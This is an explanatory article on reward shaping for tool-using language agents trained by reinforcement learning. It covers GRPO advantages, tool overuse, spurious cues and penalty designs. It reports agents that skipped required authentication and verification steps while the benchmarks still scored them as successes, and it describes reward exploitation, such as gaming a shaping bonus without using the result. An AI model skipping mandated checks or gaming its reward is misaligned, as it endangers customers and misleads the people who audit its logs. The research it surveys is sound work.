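# Reward shaping for coherent tool use in language agents trained by reinforcement learning

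## What is incoherent tool use, and how are tool-using agents trained?

A language agent is a language model connected to software tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a customer database. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call in a fixed format. A program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues until it writes a final answer. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a series of triples (r, T, o), where r is the reasoning at one step, T is the set of tools called and o is the result. One complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final answer, is a *trajectory*, which many papers call a rollout.

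Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, and the trained agents often call tools they do not need, ignore what the tools return, or skip steps their instructions require. For example, suppose an online shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order and to re-read the order after changing it. A customer asks the agent to cancel order 118 and wants to know the refund amount. The agent makes six tool calls.

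| Call | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open order 118 | Two items, $20 and $30 | Identity check should come first |
| 2. Confirm identity | Identity matches | Too late |
| 3. Calculate 20 + 30 | 50 | Unnecessary |
| 4. Open order 118 | Same as call 1 | Repeated |
| 5. Look up refund policy | Refunds take five working days | Unused |
| 6. Cancel order 118 | Cancellation succeeds | No re-reading follows |

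It then tells the customer that the order is cancelled and that $50 will come back, which is correct.

An *unnecessary call* is one without which the agent could have answered equally well, such as the calculator call, since any current model can add 20 and 30 unaided. A *repeated call* fetches something already in the context. Repeated calls are usually unnecessary too, but they are listed separately because a simple program can find them by comparing calls, without knowing what the model could have done unaided. (Opening the order again after call 6 would not have been a fault, since the order had changed.) An *unused call* is one whose result affects neither a later call nor the final answer. The refund policy lookup was unused, though a better reply would have mentioned the five days. The calculator call does not count as unused, because the agent used its result. The remaining fault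 is skipping a *required step* or taking it out of order.

These faults can conflict, because a call that adds nothing to the answer may still be mandatory. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of the logs of customer-service agents, reports 11 cases in which an agent was told to use a calculator tool but did the arithmetic in its text instead. The designer may have required the calculator because agents sometimes get arithmetic wrong, even though the call seems unnecessary when the agent gets it right.

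### Why a right answer is not enough

The most obvious problem with an unnecessary tool call is that it wastes time and money. Each call adds delay, and its result takes up context for the rest of the run. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and found that a retail task used about 70,000 to 89,000 tokens, depending on the model.

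An unused call also makes the log misleading. Someone auditing the six-call run would see that the agent looked up the refund policy and would reasonably assume that the reply reflected it. Skipped steps are more serious. If the customer had been an impostor, call 1 would have opened someone else's order before call 2 failed.

Cao and colleagues found such problems in 27–78% of the successes that τ-bench reported, depending on the model and the type of task. Their count is broad, covering false statements to the customer as well as broken rules of procedure, and another language model, GPT-5, did most of the judging. *Willful Disobedience* examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect outcome score on a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). By far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the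 same message, which is rarely harmful. But the same study found that o4-mini skipped required authentication seven times, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped verification 30 times, typically by not re-checking a record after changing it.

Those models are old, and the rates will have changed, but the gap in the scoring does not depend on the model. A score computed from the final answer and the final database state contains no information about whether the identity check came first. Developers commonly train on scores of this kind.

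### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write out the correct series of tool calls. The model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training repeatedly samples trajectories from the policy, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in better trajectories more probable and the text in worse ones less probable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward is zero at every intermediate step and a single number is given at the end. A reward that depends only on the final answer or end state is an *outcome reward*.

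Something has to decide what counts as a better trajectory. The method in most of the work on tool use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. GRPO samples a group of trajectories for the same task and compares each with the others. If trajectory i receives reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that in a group of four attempts at the cancellation, three succeed and one cancels the wrong order. With reward 1 for a correct outcome and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.75. The squared deviations are 0.0625 for each success and 0.5625 for the failure. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and the failure gets −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. The advantages in a group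 always add up to zero.

The update then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the three successful trajectories and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failed one, in proportion to these numbers. With an outcome reward, all the model's text in a trajectory has the same advantage, including tool calls. Clipping limits how much any one update can improve the training objective by moving a probability away from its old value.

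*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct trajectory's advantage is the square root of (number wrong / number right). Here, three of the four trajectories are correct, so each of those has an advantage of √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. If only one had succeeded, its advantage would have been √3 ≈ 1.73. The paper warns that a lone success may be luck, and that GRPO reinforces it more strongly because it is rare.

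If all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes; Qian and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, and neither does a group of four failures. One of the four successes might be the muddled six-call run in the table and another a clean run of four calls (confirm identity, open the order, cancel it, open it again), but the outcome reward would still not train the model to prefer the clean one. *TRCA* (2026) makes the same point about failed trajectories, which GRPO cannot rank when their outcomes are equal, even though they may differ in what happened along the way.

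Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small open models to call tools and found that up to 80% of the prompts produced no learning signal. They treated this as wasted computing and saved much of it by skipping prompts that the model had recently got right every time. Skipping these prompts also gives up a chance to improve how the agent reaches its answers. The model already gets the right answer on them, so only a further term in the reward could teach it to get there more cleanly.

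### Adding terms to the reward

A *shaping term* is any extra reward or penalty that a developer adds to the outcome reward to steer behaviour on the way. The sum or product of the two is a *composite reward*, most often

R = R_outcome + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …,

where each F is a shaping term and each w a weight. F₁ might be minus the number of tool calls and F₂ a score for following the required order. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses an asymmetry in the classical arrangement: the agent trains on the whole sum, but its performance is still judged on the original task reward alone.

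ToolRL's reward is the sum of two terms. The first is 1 if the output has all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The second ranges from −3 to 3 and measures how closely the agent's calls match a reference list in tool names, parameter names and parameter values. This gives much finer feedback than a right-or-wrong reward, but it requires a reference list of calls for every training example.

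If the terms or weights of a composite reward change during training, it becomes a *reward curriculum*. Qian and colleagues changed the scale of their reward terms during training and concluded that this helped models move from simple to complex behaviour. RadAgent, a 2026 chest-CT agent, was trained with a curriculum that added a new term partway through.

Under GRPO, even a tiny shaping term can have a large effect. In the earlier group where all four attempts succeed, suppose three are clean runs of four calls and one is the six-call run. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the rewards are 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94, and their standard deviation is about 0.0087. The advantages are +0.58 for each clean run and −1.73 for the six-call run, the same as in the group where one attempt cancelled the wrong order. A penalty of 0.1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation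 cancels the size of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general effect, that advantages grow when rewards within a group barely vary. The weight on a shaping term therefore hardly matters in groups where every answer is right, though it matters a good deal when outcomes are mixed.

### When shaping leaves the best behaviour alone

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour, as researchers knew long before language agents existed. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned a reward for making progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without ever reaching the goal.

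Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, pay

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on later rewards relative to earlier ones. Shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The paper also proves a converse: any other added reward may make a worse policy come out on top, unless one assumes more about the task.

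The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, which makes the shaping rewards along a trajectory Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Their sum is the final potential minus the initial one, so a bicycle that circles back to the same state gains no net shaping reward from the loop. For tasks that end, as an agent's tasks do, Bahrpeyma adds the condition that the final potential must not depend on what the agent did. It is usually set to zero, which makes the total −Φ(s₀) for every trajectory from that starting state.

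GRPO cancels potential-based shaping completely when it scores whole trajectories. All the trajectories in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping term, summed over a whole trajectory, adds the same constant to each reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. This safe form of shaping can therefore help only where the algorithm credits individual steps.

A lasting penalty for each tool call lies outside the theorem, so it can change which behaviour is best. Setting the potential to minus 0.01 times the number of calls so far would subtract 0.01 from the reward at each call, but the potential has to return to zero at the end, and that last step would cancel every penalty. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, a study of cooperating game-playing agents, observe that most practical shaping consists of bonuses for events and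 does not guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

Reward shaping for tool use is meant to change which behaviour is best. A pure outcome reward scores the six-call run and the clean one equally, but the developer prefers the clean one. A penalty on tool calls can correct this, but if it is too large it also discourages useful calls. If an agent answers a certain type of question correctly 70% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search, the search adds 0.2 to its expected reward. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, searching is still the better choice, at 0.85 against 0.70, and searches that add nothing are discouraged. With a penalty of 0.25, answering from memory is better, at 0.70 against 0.65, and training can then drive the rate of tool calls nearly to zero, which is one of several ways such training collapses.

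A per-call penalty is even more likely to discourage required steps. When the customer is honest, the identity check doesn't change the outcome, so it adds nothing to the outcome reward and any penalty for the call lowers the total. An agent that opens order 118, cancels it and replies makes two calls, so under a flat per-call penalty it scores higher than an agent that follows both rules and makes four. The developer can add a bonus for the identity check, but Yang and colleagues warn that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The agent would get the same bonus if it made the check and ignored the result.

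## Why do agents rewarded only for right answers make needless tool calls?

A plain outcome reward takes no account of tool calls, yet in many training runs their number grows.

### Calls that cost nothing

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, put the trade-off from the earlier search example in general form. If a right answer earns R and the developer deducts λ for each unit of cost, a call is worth making when

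P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > (λ/R) × (extra cost of the call).

An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so the right-hand side is zero and any improvement justifies a call. If an agent multiplies two-digit numbers correctly 99.9% of the time unaided and 99.99% of the time with a calculator, the best policy under this reward is to use the calculator every time, and better training would only make the agent follow that policy more consistently.

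Whether training reinforces a call that adds nothing depends on how it distributes credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces filler along with the steps that mattered, because it gives all the text in a trajectory the same advantage. GRPO also penalises sound reasoning that came before a call that spoiled the answer, a problem that *TACO* (2026) describes in agents that write and run code.

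In an extreme example from *TRIAGE* (2026), an agent examined the same fridge for 15 steps in a row during a successful 34-step trajectory. A manual audit found that five steps decided the outcome and eight more gathered new information, but GRPO reinforced all 34 equally. The paper predicts that an agent trained on thousands of such trajectories would learn to begin every task with idle inspections.

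That prediction holds only if the useless call appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. Suppose an agent attempts a problem eight times, uses a calculator in four of the attempts, and gets six right. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If three of the calculator attempts succeed and one fails, their advantages cancel and calculator use becomes no more or less probable. If all four succeed, their advantages total +2.31 and the call becomes more probable, even if the two failures had nothing to do with arithmetic. A useless call can be more common in successes by luck, or because the attempts that include it are also more careful in other ways.

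Once an agent makes a needless tool call in every attempt, GRPO cannot remove the habit. If all eight attempts at a problem open with the same calculator call, the updates that raise and lower that call's probability cancel out, whatever the outcomes. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing training algorithms often sample very few trajectories without any tool call, so training rarely compares using a tool with not using one.

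### How much tool use grows

Zeng and colleagues compared 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ran each model eight times per problem without tools and classed a problem as simple for that model if at least half the answers were right. Then they gave the models a Python interpreter. On simple problems, six models accessed through an API, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 calls per problem. Six open models averaged 0.86, and four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42. All three groups made nearly as many calls on simple problems as on hard ones.

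The four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls per problem, 65% more than the open models' 0.86. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning worsens overuse. But most of the gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls. The other three averaged 0.87, about the same as the open models, and one of them, ZeroTIR-7B, averaged only 0.21, fewer than any open model. The models also differ in many ways besides their training.

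Following a single model through training is more informative. The same team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on examples of tool use, then trained them with an outcome reward and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. The 3-billion-parameter model's tool use rose especially fast.

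Some of those extra calls could have been useful, since AIME problems are hard and the models were getting better at them. To estimate how many calls were reasonable, Zeng and colleagues defined *tool@1024* as the largest number of calls a model needed to reach a right answer, averaged over problems. They calculated it for each model before reinforcement learning, and the trained models consistently exceeded it. This suggests that some of the extra calls were needless, but a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls than it did before training.

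A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that most of the calls were needless. The researchers continued training the same models, but each call now deducted 0.05 from the reward for a right answer. Across GSM8K and two years of AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 5.1 calls to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model made about 60% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. The extra training may have hidden some of the accuracy lost by making fewer calls, but it seems unlikely that many of the dropped calls mattered.

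Search agents show a similar pattern. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one with an outcome reward, and by step 50 almost every trajectory included a search. Searches made after the agent had already found enough evidence rose to about half of all searches. Meanwhile, the agent needed search less, as the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

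A result from Chen and colleagues shows that such calls can add little accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.2% of GSM8K problems without tools or further training. After GRPO training with tools, it averaged 1.08 calls per problem and solved 90.8%.

### Do models misjudge what they know?

Zeng and colleagues offer a second explanation, that models underestimate their own knowledge. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem without tools and used the share of right answers as a measure of the model's ability to solve it. Then they let the model attempt each problem eight times with a Python interpreter. A model that judged its abilities accurately would make fewer calls on problems it could already solve, but they found no consistent relation between ability and number of calls. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time unaided, and often made none on problems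 it solved less than 20% of the time, where help would have been most valuable.

To reduce these calls, they trained the models on pairs of trajectories for the same problem, teaching them to prefer a right answer with zero or one call over a trajectory with many. Qwen3-8B then made 22.7% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 1 point, while ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer and its accuracy rose by 3 points. This confirms that many of the calls were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that misjudgement caused them, because the same training would also reduce calls made out of habit.

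Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that a model's internal activations contain information about whether it can solve a task without tools. They recorded which tasks each of six open models could solve without tools, then trained a linear classifier to predict this from the model's activations just before it began to reply. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also did well among tasks of similar difficulty, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. Yet one of these models, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

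When Sun and colleagues used the classifier's prediction to begin each reply with a sentence about whether a tool was needed, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The problem seems to lie more in how the model decides than in what it can detect. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) calls this a gap between knowing and doing. An outcome reward provides little incentive to close the gap, because a model that detects that a tool is unnecessary but calls it anyway usually gets the same reward.

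### Searching for the wrong reason

If training reinforces whatever accompanies success, it might also tie tool calls to features of the prompt that are unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Their training set had 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 mathematical ones, where Python helps. In each run, they attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind, then trained the model for 30 steps with GRPO and an outcome reward. Three of the cues suggested search: a made-up web index number, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The other three suggested code, such as a Python notebook header.

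After training on factual questions with a search cue, the agent answered mathematical questions twice, with and without the cue. Web search doesn't help with these questions, so any difference in the search rate comes from the cue. When the cue was the web index number, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with it and 0.9% without it, a rise of 39.2 points. The other two cues raised the rate by 9.5 and 20.1 points on GSM8K, and all three raised it by 7.7 to 21.7 points on DeepMath, a harder set. Agents trained without any cue searched less than 4% of the time when shown the same cues.

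Code cues on the mathematical training questions had no comparable effect on Python calls. The agent had learned only one of its two tasks. Its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, but on mathematical ones it stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers suggested that an agent associates a cue with a tool only when it has learned to use that tool well.

But the code cues might simply have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues also put code cues on the factual questions and search cues on the mathematical ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in needless tool use when the cue is present, across all cues and test sets.

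| Training questions with the cue | Cue suggests search | Cue suggests code |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (agent improved) | Searches: +7.7 to +39.2 | Searches: 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematical (agent did not improve) | Python calls: −1.2 to +2.2 | Python calls: −0.3 to +5.2 |

Even the rise of 5.2 points is probably not a learned shortcut, since an agent trained without the cue showed a rise of 4.1 in the same test. A large effect therefore required both a task that the agent was learning and a cue whose meaning fitted the tool. The evidence on meaning is fairly direct, because the factual questions stayed the same while the cues changed. The evidence on competence is weaker, because it compares one learned task with one unlearned task that also differs in subject and tool. A better check would be to train the agent until its mathematics improved and then repeat the test with code cues. Each condition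 was also a single run, so small differences mean little.

The outcome reward probably didn't correct the shortcut because, in the main experiment, the cue never appeared on a mathematical question during training, so the agent had no chance to learn that searching was pointless there. A further test, which varied how reliably the answer-tag cue went with factual questions, supports this explanation. When at least 80% of the questions carrying the cue were factual, the cue still raised the search rate by more than 8 points on both mathematical test sets. At 70% the effect disappeared, perhaps because training now included enough counterexamples.

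### Charging for each unnecessary call

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call during training. The judge read the question and the tool's name and input, then decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Necessary calls earned no bonus, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so two of them cancelled the whole reward for a right answer.

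The table shows the results on mathematical questions with the cue present.

| Cue | Test set | Search rate before | Search rate with judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index number | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.2% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Web index number | DeepMath | 22.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
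| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.3% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 55.2% |

Accuracy rose in every case, though it's unclear how much of this came from avoiding searches. In the original agent, adding the answer-tag cue lowered GSM8K accuracy by 11.8 points but raised the search rate by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches could not account for the whole drop even if every one had led to a wrong answer.

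A more serious limitation is that the paper reports the judge's effect only on mathematical questions, where never searching is the ideal policy. An agent that had stopped searching would score just as well in this table. Since the cue appeared only on factual questions in training, the judge may have worked partly by discouraging searches on those. Its standard also refers to "a competent model", not to the agent in training. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity*, different models answered the same questions ten times each without tools, and they differed substantially in which questions they could reliably answer. A search that GPT-5 Nano labels unnecessary may be one that a 7-billion-parameter model needs.

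### What the model learns anyway

Accuracy can rise during tool training for reasons that have little to do with the tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated improvements due to the tool from other improvements in two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Both could call a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, but only Qwen3-VL had prior training with it. The reward depended only on the final answer.

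Ma and colleagues tested each model on six benchmarks at regular points in training, both with and without access to the tool. Any change in accuracy with the tool equals the change in accuracy without it plus the change in the gap between the two accuracies. The averages at the start and end of training were as follows.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% | −6.4 → +2.0 |
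| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | +8.3 → +4.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL gained about 23 points with the tool, of which 15 also appeared without it. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank. The researchers added up the size of the changes over all of training and attributed 30% of the total to the tool for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These shares count both gains and losses, so the 22% does not mean that better tool use produced a fifth of Qwen3-VL's gains.

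Both models reached nearly the same final accuracy when trained with no tool as when trained with one, at 64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. So they would have learned most of what they learned without the tool. An agent that happens to crop images while its perception improves will collect more reward, and GRPO cannot separate the effect of the cropping from the effect of better perception.

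The study also shows that training with an outcome reward made tool calls less harmful. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL could answer unaided, calling the tool led to a wrong answer 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the figure fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. The models got no better at using the tool on questions they still could not answer unaided. The drop in harmful calls is to be expected, because a call reduces the reward if it spoils the answer but not if it is merely unnecessary.

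### When outcome rewards reduce tool use

Outcome rewards do not always increase tool use. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, training reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's calls on GSM8K from 1.0 to 0.5 per problem but more than doubled its calls on the harder AIME problems. The model became more selective even though the reward did not penalize calls. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found in *Diversity Over Frequency* that in some visual tasks tool use nearly disappears while accuracy rises.

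Not every increase in tool calls is wasteful. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also rose. A single call that helps with a calculation is hardly overuse, though the paper doesn't isolate the tool's contribution to the higher accuracy.

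These results fit the comparison at the start of this section if we consider the average effect of a call on the training tasks. When calls usually help, training makes them more common, including on some questions that do not need them. Training makes calls rarer when they tend to make attempts go wrong, and it may suppress useful calls as well. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that some search agents answered from memory when a question required a search, while others repeated the same query. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that often skipped its visual tools and guessed. Ma and colleagues examined 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong without calling the tool, and judged that it should have called the tool in 82 of them.

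Rewarding individual calls can also cause overuse. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared four ways of training search agents. One of them, IGPO, rewards the agent at each step for the information it gains. When the final answer is wrong, most of the remaining reward comes from these step rewards, which push the agent to keep searching.

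## How can a reward discourage calls that were not needed?

The obvious remedy is to penalize each call. But the right number of calls differs between questions and between models, and the developer rarely knows it in advance. Most of the rewards below therefore use an estimate of how many calls a task needs, and they differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

### A flat charge or a hard cap

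The simplest reward charges the same amount λ for every call:

R = R_outcome − λ × (number of calls).

A fixed penalty for each call requires no estimate of whether the call was needed. This is reasonable when the developer knows what a call is worth, but it goes wrong if the penalty also applies to failed attempts. Suppose an agent fails a hard question four times, after 0, 1, 2 and 5 searches. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.25, and GRPO gives the attempt without a search an advantage of +1.07 and the one with five searches −1.60. This trains the agent to search less on questions it cannot yet solve, where it may most need to search.

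In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) added a score for efficiency to the score for a right answer. The model then earned more reward by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong.

A hard cap ends the attempt after a fixed number of calls. Wang and colleagues allowed four searches or three runs of code in their experiments. Setting a cap assumes that no task needs more calls than the limit, and it does not discourage needless calls below the limit. Chen and colleagues point out that a cap can also cut off a sound solution to a complex problem. The attempt then counts as a failure, and training discourages the steps that were leading to the answer.

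### The fewest calls among right answers

OTC-PO, the method that Wang and colleagues settled on, multiplies the two scores:

R = R_outcome × r_tool.

A wrong answer now gets no reward, however few calls the agent made. This is an example of *gating*, which means adding a shaping term to the reward only when another condition holds, usually that the answer is correct.

To calculate r_tool, let m be the number of calls in this attempt and n the fewest calls in any right attempt at the same question. The published formula simplifies to

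r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n)) if n > 0,

r_tool = cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n = 0,

where c is a constant that the researchers set to the maximum number of calls. An attempt that matches the minimum earns the full reward of 1. If the best right attempt used one search, two searches earn 0.87 and three earn 0.71. If it used three, a fourth search lowers the reward only to 0.97, so an extra call costs less on a longer task. If it used none and c is 4, one search earns 0.87 and four earn 0.50.

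The researchers used the smallest n seen across all of training because this made training more stable than using the minimum in each group. They also made a version for PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare a group of attempts at the same question. This version always uses the cosine formula, which in effect treats zero as the ideal number of calls for every question.

The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with OTC-PO against models trained without it. Natural Questions contains real queries from search users, and HotpotQA contains questions that combine facts from several documents.

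| Algorithm and tool | Test set | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, search | Natural Questions | 3.3 → 1.0 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| PPO, search | HotpotQA | 3.7 → 1.5 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| GRPO, search | Natural Questions | 1.7 → 1.0 | 39.9% → 44.4% |
| GRPO, search | HotpotQA | 2.1 → 1.0 | 34.1% → 36.6% |
| GRPO, code | AIME 2024 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |
| GRPO, code | AIME 2025 | 2.1 → 0.8 | 26.7% → 23.3% |

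The largest reduction in calls was 68.3%, for PPO on Natural Questions. The only clear fall in accuracy in the table was on an AIME set, and it amounts to one problem out of 30. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more under PPO, from 40.3% to 35.5% on Natural Questions. For the search runs, the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the agent to search only when it lacked some knowledge, so the reward may not explain the whole reduction. However, the mathematics prompt stayed the same, and calls there fell by about two-thirds.

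On five other sets of questions, the GRPO version of the agent averaged between 0.4 searches per question on TriviaQA and 1.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, so it had not simply learned to search once each time. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, which also requires linked facts, searches fell from 2.5 to 0.9 and accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%, so the penalty probably also removed some useful searches.

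Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also found that a penalty of this kind can lower accuracy. Half of their reward depended on the answer's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The other half, given only for good answers, was exp(−0.75 × excess calls), with the excess again measured from the fewest calls recorded for a good answer. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, this penalty cut the average searches per question of an agent trained with GRPO from 2.16 to 1.03 but lowered its F1 score from 51.3 to 49.3. The researchers then added written lessons from earlier attempts and an example of a successful attempt to the training prompts. With these additions, the penalty cut searches from 2.06 to 1.62 and lowered F1 only from 54.5 to 54.1. A two-point difference on 1,000 questions may be partly chance, but it seems plausible that an agent can search less with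 a smaller loss of accuracy once it has learned to search well.

Other developers have used similar coefficients, including in *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims. But *CARE-PO* (2026) objects that the minimum comes from the policy's own attempts and drifts as the policy changes. If the agent uses a calculator once in every attempt at a problem, n is 1 and every right answer earns the full reward, even if the agent could have done the sum without it. To detect such unnecessary calls, the developer has to estimate the minimum from another source or make the agent try without the tool.

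### A budget that grows with the task

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) took the estimate from a reference solution. They built 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, and had a large model carry out tasks with them. Its calls became the reference for training smaller models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

One of the two largest terms in their reward is *coverage*, the share of the reference calls that the agent made, in the required order. On its own, coverage encourages extra calls, because a wrong guess doesn't lower it. Suppose a task has four reference calls and the agent is sure of three. Making those three gives it a coverage of 0.75. If it then tries five more calls and one matches the missing step, its coverage rises to 1. If none matches, its coverage stays at 0.75.

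To counter this, the researchers added an efficiency term:

R_efficiency = −α × max(0, n − B) / B,

where n is now the agent's number of calls and B is its budget. The budget is the number of reference calls plus a margin of β times that number, rounded up, and both α and β are 0.5. A task with four reference calls therefore has a budget of 4 + 2 = 6. An agent that makes six calls pays nothing, one that makes eight pays 0.5 × 2/6 ≈ 0.17, and one that makes twelve pays 0.5. Making too few calls incurs no penalty here, since coverage already accounts for missing steps.

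The penalty is small. Its weight in the total reward is 0.15, so a seventh call on this task lowers the reward by 0.0125. Coverage has a weight of 0.5, so matching one more of the four steps adds 0.125. Leaving the other terms aside, a guess beyond the budget still raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of matching a missing step.

To test the efficiency term, the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B twice, once without the term and once with β set to zero, which removes the margin. They measured the results on τ²-bench and two other tests of tool use, BFCL and T-Eval.

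| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Efficiency term without a margin | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Removing the term lowered scores by just under 6 points in total across the three benchmarks. The paper's conclusion gives the loss as about 9 points, but that figure matches the version without a margin. On two of the three benchmarks, agents scored lower with a no-margin budget than with no penalty, perhaps because they sometimes need a call or two to find out what a task involves. This evidence is not strong, because the BFCL score fell by about as much (6.4 points) when the researchers kept the full reward but used a different model to generate the training data.

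The budget also depends on the quality of the reference. If the larger model used a calculator to add 20 and 30, the coverage term rewards the agent for doing the same.

### Comparing with attempts made without tools

EAPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, forces the agent to try some attempts without tools. For each question it samples 16 trajectories. In at least two of them, the prompt forbids tools and the software refuses to run any call. The reward is then

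R = [d + (1 − d) × ε] × R_outcome, with ε = exp(−β(c − c_min)).

Here c is the number of calls in the trajectory, c_min is the fewest in any correct trajectory in the group, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The difficulty d is the share of the 16 trajectories that failed. A correct answer without tools always earns the full reward.

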